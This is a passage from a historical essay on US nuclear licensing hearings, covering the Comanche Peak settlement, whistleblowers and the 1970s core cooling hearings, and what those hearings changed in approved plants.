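Texas Utilities filed its response, *Applicants' Plan to Respond to Memorandum and Order* (1984), on 3 February. Its teams then re-examined thousands of pipes, supports, cables and cable trays, and found signs of deeper problems. In January 1985 the company asked the board to suspend the hearings. Over the next four years it redid thousands of drawings and calculations, replaced Gibbs and Hill, changed its law firm and edged out four senior executives. In about June 1988, six years after Walsh's call, Walsh and Doyle reviewed the plans for the new supports and found them acceptable.

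### The inspectors

Charles Atchison was a Brown & Root quality inspector whose duties included checking pipe whip restraints, heavy steel structures that stop a broken pipe from lashing about. He testified in July 1982 that he had been dismissed that April for reporting that some of them were unsatisfactory. After a three-day trial, a US Department of Labor judge concluded in December that the dismissal was a reprisal. The NRC staff's own investigation had reached the opposite conclusion. The State of Texas (1983), which took part in the licensing hearing as an interested government, urged the licensing board to adopt the judge's finding. It argued that the dismissal cast doubt on the whole inspection system, because a company that punishes inspectors for reporting defects will hear about fewer of them.

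In 1984 a federal appeals court overturned the ruling in Atchison's favor, holding that the law then protected workers who went to the government, not those who complained only to their employer. The decision did not show that his reports were wrong or that the company had another good reason to dismiss him.

He also lost two jobs at the Waterford nuclear plant in Louisiana. Labor Department investigators found that the first contractor dismissed him after newspapers reported his testimony, and the second after learning about his earlier jobs. CASE (1983) gave these findings to the NRC along with a letter from Doyle, who had testified under subpoena. Doyle could not find work and was convinced he had been blacklisted, but his letter was unsworn and did not prove why employers had turned him down.

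In the same filing, CASE explained why workers came to it instead of the NRC. Roy Combs, a worker at the plant, said in an affidavit that the NRC had left him in a waiting room where anyone could see him before a supposedly confidential interview. His general foreman afterwards called him "probably a stoolie". CASE had an interest in making the NRC look careless, but a worker in that position had good reason to hesitate. An NRC panel concluded in 1985 that some of the company's management practices might have caused mistrust. The agency later said it had found no pervasive behaviour that would endanger safe operation.

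In 1984, during the hearings on intimidation, Ellis broke down in tears while a company lawyer was questioning one of her witnesses, a young inspector. That night she called Billie Garde of the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that represented whistleblowers, and said she would quit the next day unless Garde came. Garde flew in, and CASE had experienced lawyers from then on.

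### From $779 million to $11 billion

The estimated cost of Comanche Peak had risen to about $9 billion by 1989, according to the Texas Observer, and Texas Monthly put it at more than $11 billion in 1990. Texas Utilities blamed most of the increase on changes to NRC rules after the Three Mile Island accident. Ellis and consumer groups blamed inexperienced managers and contractors who did not know the federal rules.

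The hearings did not cause the company to miss its 1980 target, because they opened in December 1981. When the board dismissed the case in July 1988, the reinspection and redesign still had almost nineteen months to run, by CASE's later count. The hearings therefore never kept a plant idle that was otherwise ready to operate.

But the hearing did help force a much larger search for errors. Texas Monthly put the cost of each year's delay at about $1 billion in expenses and interest. At that rate, the five years between the suspension of the hearings and the first operating licence, in February 1990, cost about $5 billion, or roughly half of the overrun. Texas Utilities was responsible for most of that, because the money went to redoing work that the company could not show to be sound and to interest in the meantime. The hearing was probably responsible for some of it. The staff had already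 asked for added assurance, but without the board they might have accepted a smaller review, and nobody knows how many of the original supports would have failed in an accident. The $5 billion estimate may also be too high, because the figure of $1 billion a year comes from late in the project, when the company owed the most interest.

### The $10 million settlement

Bill Counsil, whom Texas Utilities had hired in 1985 to run its nuclear operations, called Ellis in June 1986 and met her and her husband. He admitted that the plant had problems and later gave her boxes of company documents. That November he asked what it would take to settle. Ellis kept the talks secret from most of her allies for two years while CASE went on asking for donations and opposing the licence.

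By 1988 Texas Utilities had strong reasons to end its disputes. It could not charge customers for the construction until it had an operating licence, as Lacy (1989) explained in the *Texas Observer*. In February it agreed to buy a minority owner's 6.2 per cent share, which also ended the lawsuits between them, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation*. A $10 million settlement with CASE and the workers would cost it about as much as four days of delay.

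The agreement with CASE is dated 28 June 1988 in the index to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (1989). CASE and Texas Utilities signed a further stipulation with the NRC staff two days later. CASE agreed to drop its case in return for:

- $4.5 million for the expenses of its long campaign, plus $150,000 a year for five years to pay for monitoring the plant;
- a vote on the plant's nine-member Operations Review Committee, which advised management on safety;
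- access to the plant on 48 hours' notice, and the right to join inspections, request audits and attend the company's meetings with the NRC.

CASE could still speak to the press and take disagreements to the NRC. Another $5.5 million went to workers who had reported problems, many of whom said they had been harassed or forced out. Surratt put their number at about 50, while Senate staff counted 11, not including Joseph Macktal, an electrical foreman who had settled earlier. The counts may cover different groups, since the company settled with several.

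Counsil also wrote Ellis a letter for the public record, saying that CASE had revealed deficiencies in the design of substantial parts of the plant that nobody else, including Texas Utilities, "had fully recognized or discovered", and that the plant was safer as a result. Applicants rarely concede this much, but the letter was part of a bargain that Counsil badly wanted, and he later retreated from it. When Texas Utilities asked the state's utility commission for higher rates in 1990, he testified that by "deficiencies" he had meant open issues resulting from changes in NRC regulations. By then, an admission of bad management could have left the company paying for the overrun instead of its customers. The redesign is better evidence than either of his statements that CASE had found real problems.

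The licensing board reviewed the agreements, made them public and dismissed the case on 13 July. After that, its judges could no longer order the company to answer CASE, but the NRC staff kept all their powers.

### What CASE could do from inside

Ellis told Posey, a journalist who wrote about the deal, that CASE had won. Her first major recommendation on the committee was a cold hydrostatic test, in which the pipes are filled with water at higher pressure than in the usual hot test. The company compromised on a modified test with lower pressure and higher temperatures.

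CASE made more progress with the calculations used to calibrate the plant's instruments. A worker said the company's programme for checking them was inadequate, and CASE hired a consultant, who worked with him on a report for more than a year. The NRC staff and Texas Utilities both thought CASE exaggerated the importance of the problem. The company still corrected its programme, and in late 1991 an NRC inspection team called it a strength. A licensing board would probably not have spent three years on a single issue like this.

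The settlement limited CASE's ability to stop the plant from operating. In February 1990 Ellis asked the NRC to delay the first operating licence, arguing that the company's managers still could not admit problems. The NRC rejected the request the next day and issued the licence two days later. Before the settlement, she could have put the same complaint to a board, and the company would have had to answer it. The plant started up on 3 April, and that month Ellis said that she could not call it safe and had her fingers crossed.

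### CFUR is turned away

Many of Ellis's former allies saw the deal as a betrayal. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, argued that it mixed the public's interest in a safe plant with the workers' interest in compensation. The same lawyers advised CASE and represented some of the workers for a share of any award. Two former CASE board members sued to see its accounts. According to CASE's financial statement, Ellis received $175,750 for several years of work, about $32,400 a year, and she and her husband shared $35,100 for expenses. The rest went to the monitoring. Ellis took a year to publish these figures, though it is hard to call the payments enrichment.

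CFUR had relied on CASE to oppose the plant. Its *Request for Hearing and Petition for Leave to Intervene* (1988) reached the NRC in August, four weeks after the dismissal. CFUR's spokeswoman, Betty Brink, said that without a hearing nobody could litigate the remaining safety issues, such as fire risks from Kapton wiring insulation. The group could hardly have applied earlier, because it did not know the settlement was coming.

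The commissioners refused in December. They held that a group that relies on another party to represent it takes the risk that that party will stop. Judge Johnson of the federal appeals court for Texas wrote that the court had also denied a stay of the licence in February 1990 because CFUR had not shown that it would probably win. The court later rejected CFUR's case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in October 1990, according to the NRC.

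The NRC staff answered CFUR's technical concerns in a letter of January 1990 and concluded that the group had raised no new safety issue. They pointed to tests and operating experience that supported the use of Kapton. CFUR got an explanation but had no opportunity to question the people who gave it.

The commissioners' rule is a reasonable way to stop groups from sitting out a case and entering at the end, but it lets an applicant end all opposition by satisfying one intervenor. ACORN had left for lack of money, which shows how easily a case can come down to one opponent. The board could have invited other groups to take over CASE's contention before dismissing it, though this would have caused further delay.

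### An agreement not to testify

Macktal resigned from Brown & Root in January 1986 after working at Comanche Peak for a year. He complained to the Labor Department that he had been forced out in reprisal for raising safety concerns. His settlement is dated 2 January 1987, well before CASE's, and CFUR filed a copy with the NRC.

Under paragraph 3 of the agreement in CFUR (1988), Macktal promised not to appear voluntarily as a witness or party in any proceeding against the companies involved in the plant. If he received a subpoena, he had to tell Brown & Root and take all reasonable steps to resist it. His lawyers, Garde and Anthony Roisman, who also represented CASE, promised not to call him or encourage anyone else to. The terms were to stay secret until 1995. According to the Washington Post, Brown & Root paid $35,000, of which $15,000 went to Macktal and $20,000 to his lawyers.

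Macktal swore in 1988 that he had tried to withdraw before the agreement was signed, and that Garde and Roisman had told him he would owe $12,000 in expenses and might be sued. This is his side of a bitter dispute with his lawyers. But the clause is not in doubt, and it restricted both Macktal and his lawyers, who also represented the only remaining intervenor.

Texas Utilities said the clause was meant to keep Macktal out of other workers' lawsuits and had nothing to do with safety (Korosec, 1989, *Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts*). The commissioners had looked at the clause when they rejected CFUR in December 1988 and had seen no violation of the law. In April 1989 they withdrew that comment because the Labor Department was still considering the agreement, but maintained that Macktal could always take his concerns to the NRC staff. This was a narrow view of what he had lost, because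 Walsh's and Doyle's evidence had led to the redesign after CASE put it before a board, where the company had to answer it. Macktal also said the staff had not dealt properly with his own concerns.

Senator John Breaux's subcommittee on nuclear regulation held a hearing on such settlements on 4 May 1989. The week before, the NRC had warned plant operators that agreements like Macktal's were not acceptable and asked them to identify any others. At the hearing, Breaux said his concerns about the CASE settlement had been resolved, and he praised Texas Utilities for not restricting the other workers. NRC staff then reviewed the releases the workers had signed around the time of the CASE deal and found no such restrictions, although the releases signed by the group that included Atchison did not mention the right to go to the NRC.

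In March 1990 the NRC issued a final rule banning any provision in an employment agreement, including a settlement, that would prohibit, restrict or discourage a worker from giving safety information to the agency. Macktal's own agreement remained in dispute, and in 1991 the appeals court held that the Labor Secretary could not strike out paragraph 3 and hold him to the rest. He eventually lost his claim that he had been dismissed for raising concerns.

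### Ellis's reply

Ellis said she settled partly because CASE was running out of money, she had chronic back pain, and Garde's organisation was threatening to withdraw. CASE had also lost its best issue, since Walsh and Doyle now accepted the new design for the supports. The remaining question was whether the company would install them properly, and she thought she could check that better at the plant than from a hearing room. This is a good argument for monitoring the plant but a weaker one for secrecy, because if CASE could not continue, it could have told CFUR while there was still a case to join.

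The accusation of "hush money" followed Ellis for years. When opponents of the second reactor's licence repeated it in March 1993, CASE (1993) described the settlement as an exchange of one process for another. It added that the main agreements had been public since 1988, and that the Senate subcommittee, the Justice Department and the NRC had found no wrongdoing. An NRC investigation that closed that year did not substantiate Macktal's allegations either, but the investigators had never managed to interview him. Ellis also wrote that the attacks had damaged CASE's fundraising and distracted it from the plant. She expected some safety issues, including the control of work with radiation, to remain open when CASE's monitoring rights expired on 13 July 1993.

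## Where did challengers get their evidence?

Juanita Ellis got her evidence against Texas Utilities from the company's files, which the licensing rules obliged it to open to her, and from engineers who had worked at the plant and told her what was wrong with it. Most American challengers who had any success relied on some mixture of these two sources, while British objectors had little of either.

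### What a party could demand

Challengers could compel some evidence through discovery, the legal procedures by which one party can make another hand over documents or answer questions before a hearing. In the 1970s and 1980s, discovery began after a licensing board had admitted a contention. In the earlier example, operators were supposed to close a valve within ten minutes. An intervenor that doubted this figure could send the company written questions, which the company had to answer under oath, and ask for the records of any timed drills. It could then take a deposition, questioning the engineer in person and under oath well before the hearing. If the company withheld something, the intervenor could ask the judges to compel an answer, as a parents' group did at Indian Point in 1982. The judges could also subpoena people who were not parties.

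These tools were limited even before the NRC cut back most of them in 2004. Discovery covered only the subjects of admitted contentions, so an intervenor could not use it to look for problems to raise. A company's lawyers could also use it to send a volunteer group long lists of questions about the group's evidence, and a group that failed to answer might lose its contention. The NRC's staff had extra protection, because a board would make them answer written questions only if it needed the answers for a proper decision and the intervenor could not reasonably get them elsewhere.

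Before filing a contention, a challenger could use the Freedom of Information Act, which has let anyone request federal agency records since 1967. The requester does not need standing or a reason. But the Act covers only records the agency holds, not a utility's own files, and the agency may withhold trade secrets and internal advice.

Reactor manufacturers often claimed that their test data and computer programs were trade secrets. A licensing board could issue a protective order, which let named lawyers and experts read confidential documents if they promised in writing not to pass them on. At Diablo Canyon in California, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked for the plan to guard the plant against sabotage. An NRC appeal board ruled in 1977 that an intervenor could see the relevant parts of such a plan, but only through a qualified expert, and the group had trouble finding one whom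 the judges would accept. At the Windscale inquiry, Parker had kept such evidence out.

A British objector had no right to discovery. The main parties normally had to list the documents they meant to rely on and let others inspect them, but they could leave out documents that weakened their case. The inspector could summon witnesses and order people to produce documents, but an objector could only ask him to do so. Government witnesses did not have to answer questions about the merits of government policy. Britain had no freedom of information act in force until 2005, and until 1989 the Official Secrets Act 1911 made it a crime for an official to pass on almost any government information without permission. Parker and Layfield still obtained a great deal by asking, since an applicant who refused would have risked a hostile report, but this depended on somebody knowing what to ask for.

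### The core cooling hearings

American challengers often got their evidence from insiders, most clearly in the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hearings of 1972 and 1973 on emergency core cooling. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its water, the chain reaction stops but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Unless an emergency system refloods the core within a minute or so, the metal tubes around the fuel will burst and the core will eventually melt. In late 1970 engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model, and escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too crude to show that a real system would fail, but the computer programs on which the AEC based its confidence had not predicted the result.

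In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria that required applicants to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C). The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), then a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the criteria. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a sympathetic account written soon after the hearings and since put online by Princeton University, describes how the group got its evidence. A physicist brought back unclassified reports from a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, collected more at AEC headquarters, where he had gone as a consultant on environmental economics.

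In November 1971 Ford went to Oak Ridge with two physicists, Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie, and found that the scientists there generally shared their doubts. Fuel rods had swollen and burst in Oak Ridge's tests at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the AEC's limit. Kendall had calculated from the laboratory's data that about 85 per cent of the rods in a core might swell enough to block most of a cooling channel. An Oak Ridge director told the AEC that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

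By then intervenors were raising the issue plant by plant, so the AEC moved it into a single national hearing on the criteria, which opened in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities acting together, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which UCS did the technical work. The citizens' groups had no subpoena power or formal discovery, but each participant had to produce, on request, the documents it relied on.

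The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) reports that well over 50,000 pages of documents were released, including privileged memoranda that the Commission gave up "as a matter of Commission discretion". According to the sympathetic account, the Commission overruled its own hearing board on this only after the groups threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. The groups' lawyer, Myron Cherry, also received papers in unmarked envelopes.

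In one of the released memoranda, Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that analysed reactor systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had objected to the criteria four weeks before the AEC issued them. They thought nobody could calculate the cooling system's performance confidently enough to license plants on that basis. Cherry also asked the members of the AEC's task force on the witness stand whether any of them could not personally support the official testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that a system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown if one variable were 20 per cent lower, a difference other witnesses thought was within the error of measurement. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed, but admitted that Lauben understood that point better than he did.

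P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, read out the names of 28 colleagues in the laboratories and the AEC who he said shared his reservations. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that the AEC's reactor development division had kept his laboratory from discussing in its reports what the tests meant for real reactors. He believed the division wanted to avoid questions from the public.

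By April 1973 the hearing had taken 122 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The citizens' groups had spent over 50 of those days questioning other participants' witnesses. Ford and Kendall argued that without realistic experiments the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors. Three of the four manufacturers thought the interim criteria were too strict. The AEC staff proposed lowering the temperature limit to 2,200°F, limiting how deeply the cladding could oxidise, and requiring applicants to account for the swelling and bursting of fuel rods in their calculations. The commissioners adopted essentially these changes in December 1973.

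The changes concerned the reaction between steam and hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding. The reaction makes the metal brittle, so that the tubes can shatter when cold water reaches them. The final rule allowed oxidation of at most 17 per cent of the wall's thickness. By the AEC's prescribed formula, steam attacking the outside of a wall 0.6 millimetres thick would reach that limit in about 12 minutes at 2,200°F, but in about 7 at 2,300°F. Oak Ridge had observed tubes bursting, which lets steam attack the inside as well. Each side would then need to oxidise only half as deeply, and the time would fall to a quarter because it grows with the square of the depth.

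Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic". The AEC had already told its licensing boards in autumn 1972 to leave core cooling aside and proceed with seventeen new plants. In May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or reduce the power of twenty plants that relied on the interim criteria, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The hearings may have had more effect on research. In May 1973 a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took the safety work on ordinary reactors away from the division that had edited Haire's reports, and soon afterwards demanded the resignation of its director, Milton Shaw.

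Larger tests in Idaho from the late 1970s mostly produced lower cladding temperatures than the prescribed calculations had predicted, and in 1988 the NRC let companies use more realistic models. The AEC was probably right that the emergency cooling systems would work, although the dissenters were right that nobody could show it in 1971.

### The engineers who resigned in 1976

The core cooling witnesses still worked for the AEC or its laboratories when they testified. In 1976, five engineers left their jobs to speak out.

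Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in California on 2 February. According to Time, Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had been responsible for many safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry review of reactor containments. Minor said that a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the previous March had convinced him that some safety systems were inadequate. Bridenbaugh's main technical worry was that an early General Electric containment might not withstand the forces from steam rushing into its pool of water during an accident. The three men were also alarmed by the spread of nuclear weapons.

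General Electric replied that the men had never mentioned any broad concern to its managers. Time reported that all three belonged to a spiritual and self-improvement group, the Creative Initiative Foundation, and were about to campaign for a measure on California's June ballot that would have curbed new reactors. Nader announced in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had invited them to testify that month along with Robert Pollard, who had just left the NRC.

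In March, an NRC official wrote to a New York congressman that the agency had met the three men and concluded that its normal process was already giving their concerns adequate consideration. This was partly true of the containments, because the NRC and the owners were already studying the problem, but the problem was serious enough that the owners later had to strengthen the structures. The three men founded a consulting firm, MHB Technical Associates, and testified for years on behalf of states, counties and citizens' groups, including opponents of the Diablo Canyon plant and the Shoreham plant on Long Island.

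Pollard had managed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of Indian Point 3 and of plants in Texas and the Carolinas. On 13 January, the NRC's chairman, William Anders, learned on camera from a CBS interviewer that Pollard had resigned minutes earlier. The commission's *NRC Investigates Employee's Allegations* (1976) gives this account and adds that the staff had already examined and resolved every issue Pollard had raised so far.

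Pollard's *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (1976) described four problems at Indian Point. First, the regulations specified four acceptable arrangements for the valves that seal pipes running through the containment wall, and many of the pipes at Unit 3 had none of them. Pollard wrote that when he asked the staff's specialists, they told him that they knew, that other licensed plants were no different, and that it was too late to require changes. The published safety evaluation said only that the design met the "intent" of the rules. The other three problems were that water released in an accident could submerge the motors of valves needed to control the accident, that cables for duplicate safety systems ran too close together, and that a broken pipe might spin a pump's flywheel until it flew apart.

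He argued that the staff had "subverted" the scrutiny of both intervenors and boards, who worked from the staff's safety evaluation, by reporting only the favourable points in it. An intervenor who read the evaluation would not have known which questions to send.

A special NRC task group concluded in 1976 that the agency had given each of Pollard's subjects adequate consideration. The New York State Energy Office reviewed his allegations independently and agreed in January 1977, with two exceptions. It could not tell whether a tornado weaker than the one in the NRC's calculations would damage safety equipment at Unit 2, and two steam lines did not seem to meet the rules on containment valves, the subject Pollard had listed first.

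Charles Luce, the chairman of Con Edison, answered that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public, according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. But for nearly all of those years, the reactor running was the old Unit 1, not the reactors Pollard was discussing. Even a reactor that melted its core once every 2,500 years on average, the rate NRC analysts later estimated for Unit 2, would have about a 199 in 200 chance of running for twelve years without a meltdown.

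Pollard went to work for UCS and gave evidence for it over many years, including at the hearing on restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. In 1979 he told a Senate subcommittee how the NRC had reduced more than a hundred unresolved safety issues to seventeen, partly by reclassifying them. He called these methods "a series of disingenuous techniques".

Ronald Fluegge, a 28-year-old NRC engineer, resigned in October 1976 and made a harsher version of Pollard's charge. *Nuclear Plants* (1976), an article in the radical Detroit newspaper *The Fifth Estate*, quotes his interview with *The New York Times*, in which he said that the NRC was letting dozens of large plants run despite known deficiencies and issuing "carefully censored" safety evaluations. Nine other staff engineers told the press or Congress that the agency had refused to act on serious questions. The NRC asked its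 reactor staff to list their concerns and published its answers on 27 of them before the end of the year, maintaining that none required it to shut plants. Unlike Pollard, Fluegge does not seem to have become a regular witness.

The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident independently supported Pollard and Fluegge on one point. It found in 1979 that the NRC had left safety problems common to many plants unresolved for years while continuing to license plants that had them.

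### The law of 1978

People who testified against their employers often suffered for it. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, around the time the hearings opened, and he later left the agency. Haire lost his job as safety manager after testifying, though his superiors denied that this was a reprisal.

In 1978 Congress added section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act. It barred companies that held or sought NRC licences, and their contractors, from dismissing or penalising workers for helping to enforce nuclear safety law, including by testifying. A worker had 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which could order the employer to reinstate them and pay lost wages and damages. The law would not have helped Rosen, who worked for the government, but a civil service law passed the same year gave federal employees separate protection. The Labor Department later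 held that section 210 did not cover contractors at government laboratories like Haire's.

The 30-day filing deadline proved too short. Vera English, a laboratory worker at a General Electric fuel plant in North Carolina, lost her job in 1984 after complaining about radioactive contamination. A Labor Department judge found that the company had retaliated, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed her claim as late because the 30 days ran from when the company gave her notice, not from when she left. In 1990 the Supreme Court let her sue under state law instead. Courts also disagreed about whether the Act covered people who had complained only to their own managers, and Charles Atchison lost his case over Comanche Peak on that point. In 1992 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days, protected internal complaints and eased the worker's burden of proof.

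Even a worker who won had usually waited years, and the ruling concerned only the dismissal, not the defect. Retaliation and defects do not always go together. At the Catawba plant in South Carolina, NRC investigators interviewed 33 people and found several incidents of harassment and intimidation, but no sign that any inspector had passed bad work as a result. During the clean-up of the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, Richard Parks, an engineer for the contractor Bechtel, objected that managers were breaking NRC rules to keep to an unrealistic schedule. For example, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Rick Parks*, they had replaced some parts of a crane for very heavy loads with parts that were similar but not identical to the originals. NRC investigators largely confirmed his account.

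Workers who doubted that the law would protect them could give sworn statements to a group such as the Government Accountability Project and ask it to keep their names secret. *Midland/Zack* (Baci, 1982) records that in September 1982 the company building the Midland plant in Michigan told the NRC it wanted to subpoena the project because it could not find out what the workers' statements alleged. A company cannot repair a defect it has not heard about, but the details it needs to find the defect may also reveal who reported it.

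### How far to trust a dissident

The objection that dissidents are unrepresentative has some merit. Tens of thousands of engineers worked in the American nuclear industry, and a handful resigned in protest. If one in a thousand sincere and competent engineers would misjudge a safe technology as dangerous, an industry of 20,000 would produce twenty of them even if its plants were safe. A resignation is therefore weak evidence on its own. The resignations of the three General Electric engineers were weaker evidence still, because the three belonged to the same small movement and had probably not reached their conclusions separately.

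But the number of people who speak up is a poor guide to how many agree with them. Lauben raised his hand only because Cherry asked the whole panel. An AEC lawyer accidentally handed Ford a sheet advising the agency's witnesses never to disagree with established policy. A licensing board also doesn't have to judge a claim by how many people agree with it. The two engineers' claims at Comanche Peak were useful because they could point to drawings and calculations that the company then had to produce and defend. Pollard's strongest claims could also be checked, since anyone with the plans and the regulations could see whether a pipe had the required valves.

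Knowledge also goes out of date. An engineer who left in 1976 could not testify from experience about a plant finished in 1986, and the problem would be worse in AI, where developers replace their systems within months. It matters much less for an expert who keeps reading. By 1990, fourteen years after leaving the NRC, Pollard was criticising the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire on the basis of recent evaluations by the nuclear industry's own institute. At the NRC he had mainly learned how the agency's reviews worked and where it recorded its doubts, and that changed more slowly than the plants. For a particular pipe or weld, a board would still learn more from someone who had seen it that year.

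Consultants who depend on fees from opponents of nuclear power have a reason to keep finding faults, and the applicants' witnesses have a reason to find none. Cross-examination can deal with these biases reasonably well if both sides have the same documents. It worked in Kendall's case. Hostile lawyers questioned him for nearly two weeks in August 1972, and he conceded little. He told them that the engineers at Oak Ridge knew far more about emergency cooling than he did, and that he was there because he could speak more freely than they could.

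## Did US hearings improve plants, and did they delay them?

The AEC kept licensing plants despite Henry Kendall's testimony on core cooling. The AEC and the NRC have licensed more than 100 power reactors, and licensing boards have very rarely refused an application after a contested case. The main evidence for judging the hearings is therefore what they changed in approved plants and how much time they took.

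### Few refusals

At least four boards have refused to authorise a nuclear facility. The first, in 1984, denied an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois. In 1997 another refused to license a uranium enrichment plant in Claiborne Parish, Louisiana. In 2003 a board refused to let a group of utilities store spent fuel on a reservation in Utah, because the chance of a fighter jet crashing into the site was more than four in a million a year, against a limit of one in a million. In 2012 a board ruled against the proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because a French utility owned the whole project, and the Atomic Energy Act bars foreign-owned companies from holding reactor licences.

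Two of the four boards later reversed their refusals. The Byron board did so after nine months, and the Utah board did so in 2005, after hearing more evidence on whether a crash would break open a storage cask. The Claiborne and Calvert Cliffs projects did not go ahead, though Calvert Cliffs was already short of money. This count leaves out boards that withheld approval for years without finally refusing it, as at Comanche Peak.

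Added conditions are harder to count, because they may come from the board, the staff or a settlement, and only the board's appear in a ruling. Since 2000 the NRC has renewed the licences of most American reactors for another 20 years, and challengers reached an evidentiary hearing at only about four plants, all of which got their renewals. But in 2008 a board held up Vermont Yankee's renewal until its owner had properly calculated how repeated heating and cooling would wear two sets of pipe nozzles. The owner redid the calculations, although the commissioners later rejected part of the board's reasoning.

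Most challenges failed earlier, when a board decided which contentions to admit. In a March 2026 proposal, the NRC wrote that "the majority of contentions are not admitted". The share admitted has probably varied a great deal, since the test was much looser before 1989. In 1980, the Comanche Peak board accepted 25 contentions in one case. The admission rate also cannot show how many objections were sound, because a strict test discourages people from filing.

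### Three wins

The challengers' most far-reaching win came in court. The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC told its boards that they need not consider effects no party had raised and could rely on other agencies' standards on matters such as water quality. Opponents of the first two reactors at Calvert Cliffs sued, partly because the plant would discharge warm water into Chesapeake Bay. On 23 July 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the AEC had to weigh environmental costs itself at every important stage, whether or not anyone objected.

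The AEC did not appeal, and licensing slowed sharply for more than a year while its staff wrote environmental statements for dozens of plants. This was probably the largest delay that any challenger caused, but the AEC could have avoided much of it by doing the work when the law first required it. The Calvert Cliffs reactors began operating in 1975 and 1977 and still run. Later intervenors could also argue about whether a plant was needed and what the alternatives were, which the safety rules did not cover. The environmental requirement has since become lighter. A full environmental statement took three to six years in past commercial cases, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*, but in 2026 the NRC finished a shorter assessment of the Long Mott reactors in Texas in under 12 months.

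At Byron, the Rockford League of Women Voters and two local groups opposed the utility, Commonwealth Edison. The board ruled for the company on seven of the eight issues it heard in 1983, according to a party's *Proposed Supplemental Initial Decision*. The eighth was quality assurance, where NRC inspectors had found that contractors were certifying their own quality inspectors under defective procedures. If those inspectors were not qualified, their signatures did not show that the work was sound. The company had begun reinspecting samples of the work, but the board found the evidence before it inadequate and denied the licence on 13 January 1984.

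In May an appeal board agreed that the record could not support a licence, but told the judges to hear evidence on the reinspection. After hearing it, they approved the plant on 16 October, as Commonwealth Edison noted in its brief for the next appeal. The intervenors objected that the company had relied on Sargent & Lundy, the firm that designed the plant, to decide whether the defects mattered, and that the board had excluded their own evidence on design. The first objection was reasonable, since a firm is not a neutral judge of departures from its own design. The NRC's inspectors found the problem, but because of the refusal the company had to prove in public that it had dealt with it.

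The Claiborne case lasted seven years. Louisiana Energy Services, a consortium that included the European enrichment company Urenco, applied in 1991 to build its plant between Forest Grove and Center Springs, two small Black communities. A local group, Citizens Against Nuclear Trash, intervened. Its witness, the sociologist Robert Bullard, calculated the share of Black residents within a mile of the sites the company had considered. The share averaged about 28 per cent across the first 78 sites, 37 per cent across the 37 left after the first cuts, and 65 per cent across the last six. At the chosen site it was 97 per cent.

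These figures did not prove intent, because a search for cheap, empty land in the rural South could produce the same pattern. The board nevertheless ruled in May 1997 that the NRC staff had to investigate whether race had played a part, and that the staff had overlooked how closing the road between the two communities would affect people who walked along it. In December 1996 it had also found that the company had not shown it could pay for the plant. The commissioners later reversed the finance ruling, and in April 1998 they rejected the discrimination inquiry but upheld the ruling on the road. The company withdrew that month.

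The company applied again in 2003, for a site in New Mexico. The NRC granted that licence in 2006, after a settlement with the state that limited how much depleted uranium the company could store there and for how long. The plant opened in 2010. The Louisiana challengers had protected their own communities, which was all that many of them wanted, but they had not kept the technology out of the country.

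### Improvements without a ruling

A tally of rulings leaves out concessions that applicants made before the board ruled. In 1971 the owner of the newly built Palisades plant in Michigan agreed to add cooling towers and equipment to reduce radioactive discharges, and its opponents dropped their challenge to the licence. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, opponents of a licence renewal complained that the owner had no adequate plan to measure corrosion in the steel shell around the reactor. The owner promised measurements, and the board dismissed the complaint as moot. It then admitted a new one about how often the owner would measure, and the owner promised to do so more often. The board ruled for the owner in 2007, but by then the challengers had got a good part of what they asked for.

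NRC judges also believed that the prospect of a hearing improved the work done beforehand. An appeal board wrote in 1974 that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined. In 1981, B. Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the licensing board panel, told a commissioner that the staff and applicants prepared their reports more carefully if the public was going to examine them.

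These judges were well informed, but they were describing the value of their own institution. Some evidence points the other way. The Comanche Peak staff knew that CASE would question them, yet the board still rebuked them for accepting sloppy work. Robert Pollard thought his colleagues wrote their evaluations to give intervenors as little as possible to attack. Comparing contested and uncontested plants would not easily settle the question, because opponents tended to choose plants that already had problems or were near cities.

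### What held plants up

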